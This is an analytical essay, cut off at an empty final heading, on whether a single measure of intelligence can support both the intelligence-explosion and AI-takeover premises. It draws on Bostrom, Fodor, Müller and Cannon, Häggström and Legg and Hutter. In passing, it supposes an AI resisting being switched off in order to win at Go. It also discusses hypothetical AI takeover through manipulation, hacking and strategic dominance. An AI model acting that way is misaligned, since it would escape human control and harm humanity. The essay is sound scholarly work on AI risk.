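# Can one measure of intelligence support both the growth premise and the danger premise of the AI risk argument?

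## The two premises and what a single measure would have to do

The intelligence explosion argument is the best-known argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten the survival of humanity. Its first step is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would design systems more intelligent than itself, those systems would do the same, and before long there would be machines far more intelligent than any person. Its second step is that such machines could take control from humanity. Both steps use the word "intelligence", and critics suspect that its meaning changes between them, from something like skill at designing AI to something like the ability to get one's way. A defender could respond by producing a formal measure of intelligence, a rule that assigns a number to every system in some class, and showing that both steps hold when intelligence is defined by that measure. The dispute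 is over whether any measure can do this.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's version

The statistician I. J. Good put forward the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote in his opening sentence that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

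The inference from "all intellectual activities" to "machine design" is valid, but it yields only one step. An explosion requires the step to repeat, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the repetition implicit. The first machine must build a second that is better at intellectual work, *including building machines*. If the second machine were better at mathematics but worse at engineering, the chain could stop there.

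The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most discussed modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his definition of a superintelligence as a mind that far surpasses "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offers this definition tentatively, and Wilks (2019) reports that Bostrom concedes a similar wording is vague. Wilks also explains that such a definition has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess without anyone fearing for the human species.

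Bostrom also puts the growth of intelligence into an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *dI/dt* the rate at which it rises. *O* stands for optimization power, the effort that people or machines put into making the system more intelligent, and *R* for recalcitrance, the difficulty of making it more intelligent by such effort. At first people supply most of the effort. At a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and from then on *O* rises with *I*. Suppose that optimization power is simply proportional to intelligence, so that *O = aI*, and that recalcitrance stays at a constant value *k*. Then

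$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{a}{k}\,I$$

$$I(t) = I_0\,e^{(a/k)t}$$

where *I*₀ is the intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth, the growth of money at compound interest. However high *I* climbs, the next doubling takes as long as the last.

That time depends on *a/k*. At a rate of 10 per cent a month, intelligence doubles about every seven months and reaches a thousand times its starting value in just under six years. Growth at 1 per cent a year is also exponential, but the first doubling takes almost seventy years. Bostrom distinguishes slow takeoffs (decades or centuries) from moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). He thinks a moderate or fast takeoff is likely because he expects optimization power to rise steeply and recalcitrance to fall.

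The growth premise depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, say because a system makes the easy improvements first, the rate of growth settles towards a constant. In the long run, intelligence then grows linearly rather than explosively. Benthall is wrong that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists several ways of raising intelligence, including better diet and drugs, for which Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise. Bostrom thinks AI at around human level would be a more favourable case for growth, at least for a while.

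Benthall also complains that Bostrom supplies no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, and this complaint is harder to answer. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, defends Bostrom. It points out that he calls his equations "intended for illustration only" and allows that an ability profile could be represented in many dimensions instead of one. It would therefore be unfair to treat the equation as his theory of what intelligence is. But his argument in words has the same structure as the equation. Something has to feed back into its own increase, and it has to either bring control itself or also increase whatever does.

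### One word in two premises

Stripped of equations, the argument rests on two claims:

1. The growth premise: a sufficiently intelligent AI would produce rapidly more intelligent successors or versions of itself.
2. The danger premise: a sufficiently intelligent AI could take control from humanity.

The two premises together should imply that once people build an AI intelligent enough to start the growth process, some AI could soon take control. Showing that it *would*, or that the outcome would be bad, requires a further premise about the AI's goals. That premise has a large literature of its own, and the difficulty about intelligence arises even without it.

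"Intelligent" occurs twice in the growth premise, once for the AI that does the designing and once for the AI it produces. In Bostrom's equation, the first is the *I* that optimization power, *O*, depends on, and the second is the *I* whose rate of change is on the left. The designer needs AI-design ability, meaning skill at making better AI systems, including better versions of itself. If *I* simply means AI-design ability, it is natural to assume that optimization power rises with *I*. If *I* means overall cognitive performance, that assumption is a bet that gains in overall performance include gains in design ability, and that design work in turn raises overall performance.

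The word occurs once in the danger premise, where the relevant ability is strategic power, the ability to get one's way against opposition in the real world. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", which Benthall explains as a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university argument map of the book, puts the claim in its own box and words it strongly, stating that the AI has the cognitive *and physical* means to bring every resource on Earth, including humans, under its control.

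The two premises also rest on different kinds of evidence. The evidence for the growth premise comes from engineering. Ord lists modest cases in which AI has already helped to improve AI, such as by finding a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices and writing code for new AI systems. The evidence for the danger premise comes largely from the history of our own species. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with the later book, Bostrom argues that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. MIRI makes the same point by comparing us with chimpanzees, over whom our intelligence and accumulated knowledge give us a decisive advantage. But that advantage combines many things, including language, trade, law, warfare and several thousand years of written records. Skill at designing AI is a very recent addition, so evidence that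 the whole combination brings dominance does not yet show that this skill does.

This raises the worry that the argument equivocates, meaning that it uses one word in two senses and so looks valid when it is not. Suppose someone reasons that Anna is a strong chess player, that anyone strong can help carry a piano upstairs, and that Anna can therefore help carry the piano. Both premises may be true and the conclusion false, because "strong" means good at chess in the first premise and muscular in the second. The premises therefore don't guarantee the conclusion, as they must in a valid argument. Using one sense throughout makes the argument valid but leaves one premise unsupported. If "strong" means muscular, we have no reason to think Anna is strong, and if it means good at chess, we have no reason to think that strong people can help carry a piano.

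A third premise could also repair the argument. If we discovered that strong chess players are nearly always muscular, we could add that as a premise, and the argument would work again with "strong" used in two openly different senses. In the AI argument, a bridging premise of this kind would link AI-design ability to strategic power. It would be a substantive claim about AI systems, so it would need evidence and could not be established by definition.

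Müller and Cannon raise a related objection to the wider argument for existential risk. They hold that its premises seem to be true only if "intelligence" has two meanings, while the argument is valid only if it has one. The two meanings are general intelligence and instrumental intelligence, which is skill in pursuing goals that something else has fixed. Their objection concerns the premise about what an AI might want, so even if it succeeds, it does not settle whether AI-design ability and strategic power go together. Both disputes still involve the same logical requirement, that a term linking two premises must have the same meaning in each.

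### The demands on a measure

A formal measure looks attractive because a number would mean the same thing in both premises. To support both, though, it would have to meet five requirements.

A single measure must compare very different systems. Bostrom's argument covers people, governments, emulated brains and computer programs, and the successors in an intelligence explosion might resemble none of these. Tests that psychologists built for humans are a poor guide. Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and says we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be little more than a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions. MIRI adds that any single score for the chess computer Deep Blue, or for Google Maps, would hide important skills and deficits. Muehlhauser (2012) suggests something like scoring every system on its optimization power, roughly its skill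 at reaching goals, over a standard distribution of environments, with a penalty for the resources it uses. Researchers also differ on what to score. Ord contrasts those who measure what a system can do with those who measure how efficiently it learns to do new things, and the two groups could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

The differences or ratios between scores must also mean something. From a ranking alone, we know that one system is more intelligent than another, but not by how much. That may be enough for the danger premise, which requires only a threshold above which a system could take control. The usual case for the growth premise requires more because it relies on proportionate increase, in which a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent makes a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* illustrates the difficulty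 by asking whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots as another in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Each answer implies a choice of scale, and growth that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another, such as its logarithm.

To support the growth premise, a high score must imply great AI-design ability. This link can be empirical rather than logical. We can read the temperature from a column of mercury only because mercury happens to expand predictably as it warms, and an intelligence score could likewise be a reliable sign of design ability without being the same thing. But the score would have to remain reliable for systems well beyond any that anyone has tested, since the growth premise is mostly about those systems.

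A high score must also imply great strategic power, again at levels that nobody has observed. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", the abilities that matter most in a takeoff: intelligence amplification (that is, AI-design ability), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Benthall observes that the explosion itself requires only the abilities that bear on raising intelligence. To support both premises, a measure would have to guarantee that a system strong in intelligence amplification was also strong in enough of the other abilities to prevail over human opposition.

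Finally, the measure must not make one premise true by definition while leaving the other without support. Bostrom's earlier definition of superintelligence, from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), requires superiority in "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", according to the full wording in an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala. A machine that outdoes everyone in wisdom and social skill is already well on its way to strategic power, so this definition makes the danger premise easier to support. It also makes the growth premise harder to support, because an AI that designs better AI must now produce successors with more wisdom and social skill too, and nothing in Good's reasoning about machine design shows that it will. If intelligence is instead defined as AI-design ability, it is almost a truism that a more intelligent AI designs AI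 better, but the danger premise needs an explanation of how a brilliant engineer comes to overpower a government. MIRI considers the claim that a gain in intelligence must bring a gain in power too strong, unless "intelligence" already names a kind of power, in which case the claim is trivial.

### The main answers

James Fodor distinguishes three senses of "intelligence" and argues that none of them makes both premises true. Defenders of a single measure reply with the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including those that call for designing AI or defeating opponents. David Chalmers argues that two abilities suffice if one amplifies itself and the other rises with it. Another answer is that one number can rank systems for both purposes as long as no system is better than another at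 AI design but worse in strategic power. A more radical doubt is whether strategic power is an ability of the system itself, since it depends on the system's resources and opponents.

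## The objection that no single sense of intelligence makes both premises true

James Fodor sets out the charge of equivocation at length in a five-part critique of *Superintelligence* (2018). He thinks the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that Bostrom never settles what intelligence is, and he finds Bostrom using the word in three senses. He ties each to particular pages of the book:

- The bundle sense (page 22): the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can perform.
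- The quantity sense (pages 70 and 76): a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness on a single scale. IQ is the closest familiar example.
- The planning sense (page 107): skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which means working out how to reach a given end.

Something can easily be intelligent in one of these senses and not in another. People have many cognitive abilities, and Fodor thinks that some help one another, some are largely unrelated and some interfere with one another. A single number may therefore describe the bundle badly. The planning sense covers only one ability in the bundle, and IQ tests mostly measure others, namely mathematical, spatial and verbal memory and reasoning.

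### Fodor's dilemma

Like Good, Bostrom infers that an AI better than people at every mental task will also be better at building AI. That follows in the bundle sense of intelligence. Fodor objects that Bostrom's further conclusion of exponential growth needs the quantity sense, because the growth equation represents intelligence as a single variable rather than a bundle of skills.

Bostrom therefore faces a dilemma. If intelligence is a bundle of skills, getting better at AI design may mean improving many of them, each in the right way and in the right balance with the others, and a system that improves some need not improve the rest. For instance, if writing code takes half the time of an AI project, a system that learns to write code instantly only doubles the project's speed. If intelligence is instead a single quantity, exponential growth at least makes sense, but a system with a great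 deal of that quantity might be no good at building AI. We can easily imagine a machine that reasons abstractly and passes IQ tests but cannot design a better machine.

The danger premise has a similar problem. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire all six cognitive superpowers and use them to escape its constraints and gain a decisive advantage. Fodor doubts that a system skilled only at planning would achieve this. Planning helps with scientific research, conversation and manipulation, but each also requires many other abilities. It is reasonable to expect the superpowers only if the AI already exceeds people in nearly every cognitive ability. The danger premise therefore requires the bundle sense of intelligence, and Fodor finds no reason to expect explosive growth in intelligence in that sense.

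He sums up his judgements in a table, which also has two rows about the AI's goals:

| Outcome | Bundle sense | Quantity sense | Planning sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Very unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Full set of superpowers | Very likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Very unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals stay fixed | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Fodor doesn't rate both a quick takeoff and the full set of superpowers as likely in any column. He admits that the ratings are vague and subjective, and two of them don't match his own arguments. He rates a quick takeoff as very unlikely in the bundle sense, but he has argued only that nothing in that sense guarantees one. He rates it as likely in the quantity sense, although he has argued that a system could have plenty of the quantity and be useless at building AI. By his own reasoning, both entries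 should be "unclear". Changing them would still leave no column where a quick takeoff and the superpowers are both likely. But a defender of Bostrom could then look to the bundle sense, where the superpowers have support and growth is an open question.

### Growth without a single quantity

A commenter on Fodor's critique argued that asking for a single quantity is beside the point, because an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. The commenter added that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability, and gave the example of Tim Ferriss, a writer and investor who used a handful of learning techniques to succeed in several unrelated fields, perhaps without raising his IQ. Fodor answered that the original argument for self-sustaining growth becomes much weaker if there are several quantities. In his view, human minds and the history of AI research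 both suggest that intelligence consists of many functions suited to particular tasks, and Bostrom would need positive reasons to think that a few general factors account for most of it.

The reader is right about the logic. Physics and instrument-making are different skills, and each has helped the other advance for centuries. But several abilities will grow explosively together only if gains in one produce large enough gains in the others, and Bostrom has to give reasons for expecting that. Ferriss is weak evidence for it. We know about him because he succeeded, and others may have used the same techniques and failed.

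Benthall, himself a critic, offers defenders a better reply. He observes that an explosion requires only the abilities that bear on raising intelligence. If so, an AI that is bad at writing poetry and recognizing jokes could still build a better AI designer. Fodor's bundle would then include only the skills that make up AI-design ability. There may be several of these, but we could judge their combined effect by the quality of the systems they produce, so the variable in Bostrom's equation could stand for AI-design ability.

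Limiting intelligence to a few technical skills answers the complaint that the growth premise has no variable, but it weakens the case for the danger premise. Of the six superpowers, those skills would guarantee only intelligence amplification. Benthall doesn't pursue this point because he is arguing that an explosion is unlikely, and for that purpose he provisionally accepts that a system with a large enough advantage in intelligence would determine the fate of the world. His paper therefore contains the shift in meaning that worries Fodor, since he uses "intelligence" for a few technical skills when he discusses growth and returns to the older, wider sense when he grants the danger.

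Benthall suggests an ability that might connect the two premises, which is prediction. He holds that getting better in any domain partly means getting better at predicting what will happen there, and he treats hacking and social manipulation as partly matters of prediction. A measure of predictive skill might serve in both premises if prediction were the core of both AI design and strategy, but prediction is only part of each. For example, someone who can predict exactly how a crowd will react to a speech still needs a way to address the crowd.

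Benthall also thinks that prediction is hard to improve by self-modification. He models it as Bayesian inference, in which a system starts with probabilities for various hypotheses and revises them as data come in. The system could calculate its revisions more accurately until they were exact, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting probabilities without data, and to get more data it has to interact with the outside world. These limits show that improvement through better algorithms must end somewhere, but not how far below them an AI would start, and Benthall accepts that his argument isn't decisive. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also argues that the growth assumptions lack support. These objections would remain even if everyone agreed on what "intelligence" meant.

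### Why AI abilities do not lie on one line

Fodor's quantity sense assumes a scale on which every system has a place. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such scale is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A system can be good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at others, so intelligence in this sense has an enormous number of dimensions.

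To reduce a system's cognitive abilities to one number, someone would have to sort cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each and choose a rule for combining the scores. One model might give a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different result. Picking out objects in a cluttered room, for example, takes extremely complex visual processing, but it's unclear why this should belong to the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Yet if we leave vision out, we exclude a huge part of human cognition.

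This objection weakens the growth premise most. A graph of an intelligence explosion has time on one axis and intelligence on the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that unless intelligences have a linear order, intelligence can't grow exponentially.

The choice of scale would matter little in practice if, as a defender might hope, systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. IQ scores may go with a wider set of capacities in people, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this would be a correlation in one species. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and prone to surprising errors even where it generally does well. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots "savant" systems because they combine abilities far beyond ours with deficits that most adults don't have.

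Some of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence comes from image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. On this view, the classifier has a real skill that works differently from ours and so fails in different places, though some critics conclude from the errors that classifiers understand nothing. We therefore can't infer from a single bizarre mistake that an AI lacks intelligence, or from a brilliant score on one test that it has broad abilities.

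Examples of particular AI failings date quickly, since a system that fails at a task this year may manage it next year. The argument from design will last longer, because it assumes only that minds that work differently will have different strengths. But it doesn't show which abilities an AI will have without the others. An AI could be very bad at many things that people find easy and still be very good at both AI design and strategy.

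The weights are arbitrary only if nobody says what the score is for. An employer looking for a translator can reasonably ignore chess. Likewise, someone interested in the growth premise can give most weight to the tasks that matter in AI research, and someone interested in the danger premise can favour the tasks that matter in a struggle for control. But these are two different scores, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

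### Cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals

Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, instead distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals. He responds to the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions by arguing that a competent head on a body without arms or legs would not escape from one. He credits human dominance to upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain that can acquire culture, which together allowed people to develop better and better tools. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly separate intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology.

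Vinding also doubts that the cognitive abilities we most admire are the ones that bring power. The mathematician John von Neumann was a genius, but he reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the enemy tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Vinding thinks putting him in charge would have been a poor way to take over the world, and that Putin or Trump would be a better model. This anecdote illustrates what it would be like to have great mathematical ability and little political ability, but it can't show that the two are generally separate. Vinding accepts that differences in IQ have real consequences.

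Vinding compares intelligence to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), a single informative number that depends on countless things. He asks why we should fear that intelligence will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level when we don't fear this of GDP. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because GDP can grow at a compound rate even though no single thing lies behind it. He also acknowledges that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly at times.

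Vinding makes that concession while discussing how machines already help to build machines, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016/2024). He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. The chipmaker Intel uses computers to design its chips, so each faster chip helps it to design the next. Naam regards Intel as a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, but its percentage growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding adds that even if a million times as many agents were working on software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

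Naam wrote in 2010 about companies where people still did much of the design work, so we can't tell from his examples what would happen if machines did nearly all of it. But Vinding's point about hardware and energy doesn't depend on who does the work.

Vinding's distinction creates a second dilemma for anyone who wants a single measure. If intelligence means cognitive ability, better software might raise it quickly, but it is only part of what brings power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, more of it does bring more power, at least when the goals require power. But this ability also depends on factories, energy supplies and much else, so rapid improvement in software doesn't show that it will grow quickly. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Vinding suggests that people's beliefs about AI takeoff may largely depend on which of two simple models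 they favour. The models differ over how much of our ability to achieve goals consists of individual cognitive ability.

The economist Robin Hanson has long questioned the idea of a sudden, local intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the scenario, in which a single AI and a small team, with tiny resources by global standards, find a big innovation in AI architecture and then advance quickly. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, lists "The Betterness Explosion" (2011) among Hanson's main pieces on AI. That title suggests a useful test of the argument, replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". Someone who discovered how to make things better could then use the discovery to become better at making things better, and might soon be better at winning elections and wars. Few people would find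 this story convincing, because "better" doesn't name one thing that a discovery could increase.

The ability to design AI may pass this test, since researchers can check whether one system builds better AI than another. But if "intelligence" means this ability, the argument's claims about elections and wars no longer follow.

### A separate charge about goals

The last two rows of Fodor's table concern whether an AI could have absurd goals and keep them. Müller and Cannon base their own charge of equivocation on this question, and it is easy to confuse with the one about growth and power. They mark the two senses of "intelligence" with letters, *g* for general and *i* for instrumental. In outline, their reconstruction of the argument for existential risk runs as follows:

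1. Superintelligent (*g*) AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence (*i*) can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent (*g*, *i*) AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They think the first is true of general intelligence and the second of instrumental intelligence, but that the argument is invalid because nothing connects the two senses. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't fix this, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, while an AI would need the whole of general intelligence to escape human control.

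Müller and Cannon then try using one sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and an AI that greatly exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. The singularity claim is hard to defend if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is already superhuman in this sense but harmless, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider more than the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why an AI capable of such thoughts couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They still think a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage, but without a singularity.

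In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could think about ethics and reconsider its goals, but it would need a standard for comparing them, and the only one it has is the goal it already holds. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers preserving ecosystems instead. It will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which in most situations is its present one. There are exceptions, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, since switching would then save the paperclips.

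Häggström deals with the thoughts AlphaGo lacks in the same way. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means the number of games it wins, and killing humans doesn't change that number, it will correctly conclude that the utility is zero. Intelligence involves rejecting false claims as well as accepting true ones. Häggström can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that serves no goal, so he sees no need for a further, general kind of intelligence.

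Häggström could be wrong if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his case for stable goals partly assumes it is false. He thinks this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe without reducing it to zero. His reply about goals is strong. Müller and Cannon have shown that a very intelligent AI could consider moral claims, but they also need to show that it would *care* about them.

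Neither side asks whether an AI that is good at designing AI would also be good at gaining power. Müller and Cannon put growth and danger into one premise. In it, they claim that superintelligence would arrive through AI's ability to improve itself or develop further AI, and that people would lose control. If "intelligence" means something different in each claim, the change goes unnoticed because they use the letter *g* for both meanings.

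Häggström says that a sufficiently high level of instrumental intelligence is just what an AI needs to fill the world with paperclips, because such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. This makes the danger premise close to true by definition, but it does not explain how an AI would reach that level. He lists self-improvement among the goals that a sufficiently intelligent AI is likely to adopt whatever its final goal, but this only gives the AI a motive to improve itself, and Benthall notes that an intelligence explosion also requires the capability to do so.

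Using "instrumental intelligence" in both premises doesn't fill this gap, since a system can be good at achieving some goals and bad at achieving others, just as a good diplomat may be a bad plumber. In a footnote, Häggström calls intelligence multidimensional and says that increasing it means raising one or more dimensions without lowering any others. This definition avoids the arbitrary weights that trouble Chilson and Schwitzgebel. But it also counts an AI as more intelligent if it gets a thousand times better at AI design and no better at negotiation, deception or war. An AI could keep becoming more intelligent in this way without gaining any of those strategic skills.

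If an AI's programming ability improves in a self-reinforcing cascade, its understanding of physics or psychology might improve too, or it might lag far behind. MIRI treats this as an open question, and as one of five that are central to Bostrom's case.

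## The reply that goal achievement across environments serves both premises

The most direct way to keep the meaning of "intelligence" fixed is to count goals of every kind together. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) does this by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It treats intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities help an agent succeed, including reasoning, planning, learning and any that humans lack. Because the definition doesn't list these capacities, it avoids Fodor's question about which skills intelligence includes. It still requires a way to add up success in very different environments, and Legg and Hutter's formula is one way to do this.

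### How the score works

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but different environments reward different things.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round. The agent guesses how many will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test can take this form.

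The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
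- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K(μ)* is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen simple computer, the "reference machine".
- 2 to the power −*K(μ)* is the weight of the environment.
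- *Υ* (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) as part of intelligence. In an IQ test question about which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

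### The case for the measure

Both abilities in the AI risk argument fit this framework. In one environment, the agent writes AI programs and is rewarded for how well they work. In another, it faces opponents who want to stop it and is rewarded for beating them. Doing badly in either environment lowers the agent's score.

The range of environments also makes the score hard to raise with a single trick. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an AI with good rewards across all environments would have to be creative in environments that reward creativity and recognize patterns in those that reward pattern recognition. It would also have to learn and adapt, since the goals are hidden in some environments and change over time in others.

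Specialized programs score low as a result. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it is a complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records the reward that followed each action and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward. That program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

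Legg and Hutter's measure partly answers a question from Müller and Cannon, who class it as a measure of instrumental intelligence. They ask whether superhuman game programs are harmless because they have too little instrumental intelligence or because their intelligence is too specialized. On Legg and Hutter's measure, these are the same explanation, since a specialist is an agent with a low score. But the measure can't explain how a program like AlphaGo would come to consider anything beyond the Go board, because it only scores agents as they are.

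The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to simpler ones, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter cite proofs that AIXI comes to perform optimally in any environment where a general agent could do so. They conclude that agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful and general.

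No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate a real system's score exactly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a sample of environments, but a sample that follows their weights would consist mostly of very simple ones, and we would learn little from it about a system's ability in AI research or political conflict.

### Three systems in the middle range

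A simplified version of the measure shows how much a score reveals about the two abilities. It has three groups of environments, with a weight of 0.1 for AI design, 0.1 for strategic contests and 0.8 for everything else. Three systems earn the following rewards:

| System | AI design (weight 0.1) | Strategic contests (weight 0.1) | Everything else (weight 0.8) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
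| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

A's total, for example, is 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.40. A and B score as equally intelligent, although A excels at AI design and B excels in contests. C outranks both, despite being much worse than A at AI design and much worse than B in contests, because of its scores in environments unrelated to either premise.

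This is a problem for the growth premise. If A designs C, its successor is more intelligent by this measure, as the premise says it should be. But C is a poor designer, so the chain may stop there. The danger premise has the same problem. If B is just strong enough to take control from humanity, we can't conclude that every system scoring at least 0.51 could, because A and C would both fail.

Near the maximum, the inference from score to ability does hold. A system with a total of 0.99 has lost only 0.01 of the available score. Even if it lost all of this in AI design, where a reward of zero would cost it 0.1, its reward there would still be 0.9. The same is true of contests, so such a system must be very good at both. In general, when a group of environments has weight *w*, a total score of *T* guarantees an average reward in that group of at least

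$$1 - \frac{1 - T}{w}$$

The guarantee weakens quickly as the total score falls. A system with a total of 0.95 might score only 0.5 in AI design, and one with a total of 0.90 might score zero there and be perfect at everything else.

The real weights make this much worse. Chess already has a small weight, and AI research or a war would presumably have a far smaller one, because a realistic description of either would be far longer than the rules of chess. If all the environments that resemble AI research had a combined weight of one in a million, a score would guarantee some ability at AI research only if it was less than one millionth below a perfect score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind these weights. Legg and Hutter admit that a different reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more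 intelligent, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines.

A defender could reply that A, B and C are artificial. I can give them any scores I like, but real systems may not be able to combine abilities so freely. Legg and Hutter describe a series of simple agents in which each remembers more than the last or plans further ahead, and each generally does better across environments. If AI develops like this, a higher score will usually mean more of both abilities. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a claim about how AI systems improve, and the formula is compatible with that claim being true or false.

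AIXI, at the very top of the scale, has the highest *average* reward, but it doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, so after a dozen rounds any intelligent player will keep answering "yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive by luck.

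The agent with the best policy overall can therefore fail badly in an unusual environment. This matters more for the danger premise than for the growth premise. A failed experiment in AI design usually wastes some time and computing power, and the agent can learn from it, but an AI that tries to overpower humanity and fails may not get a second attempt. Legg and Hutter report optimality proofs mostly for problems of the first kind, where no mistake ruins everything afterwards.

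### The ceiling on the score

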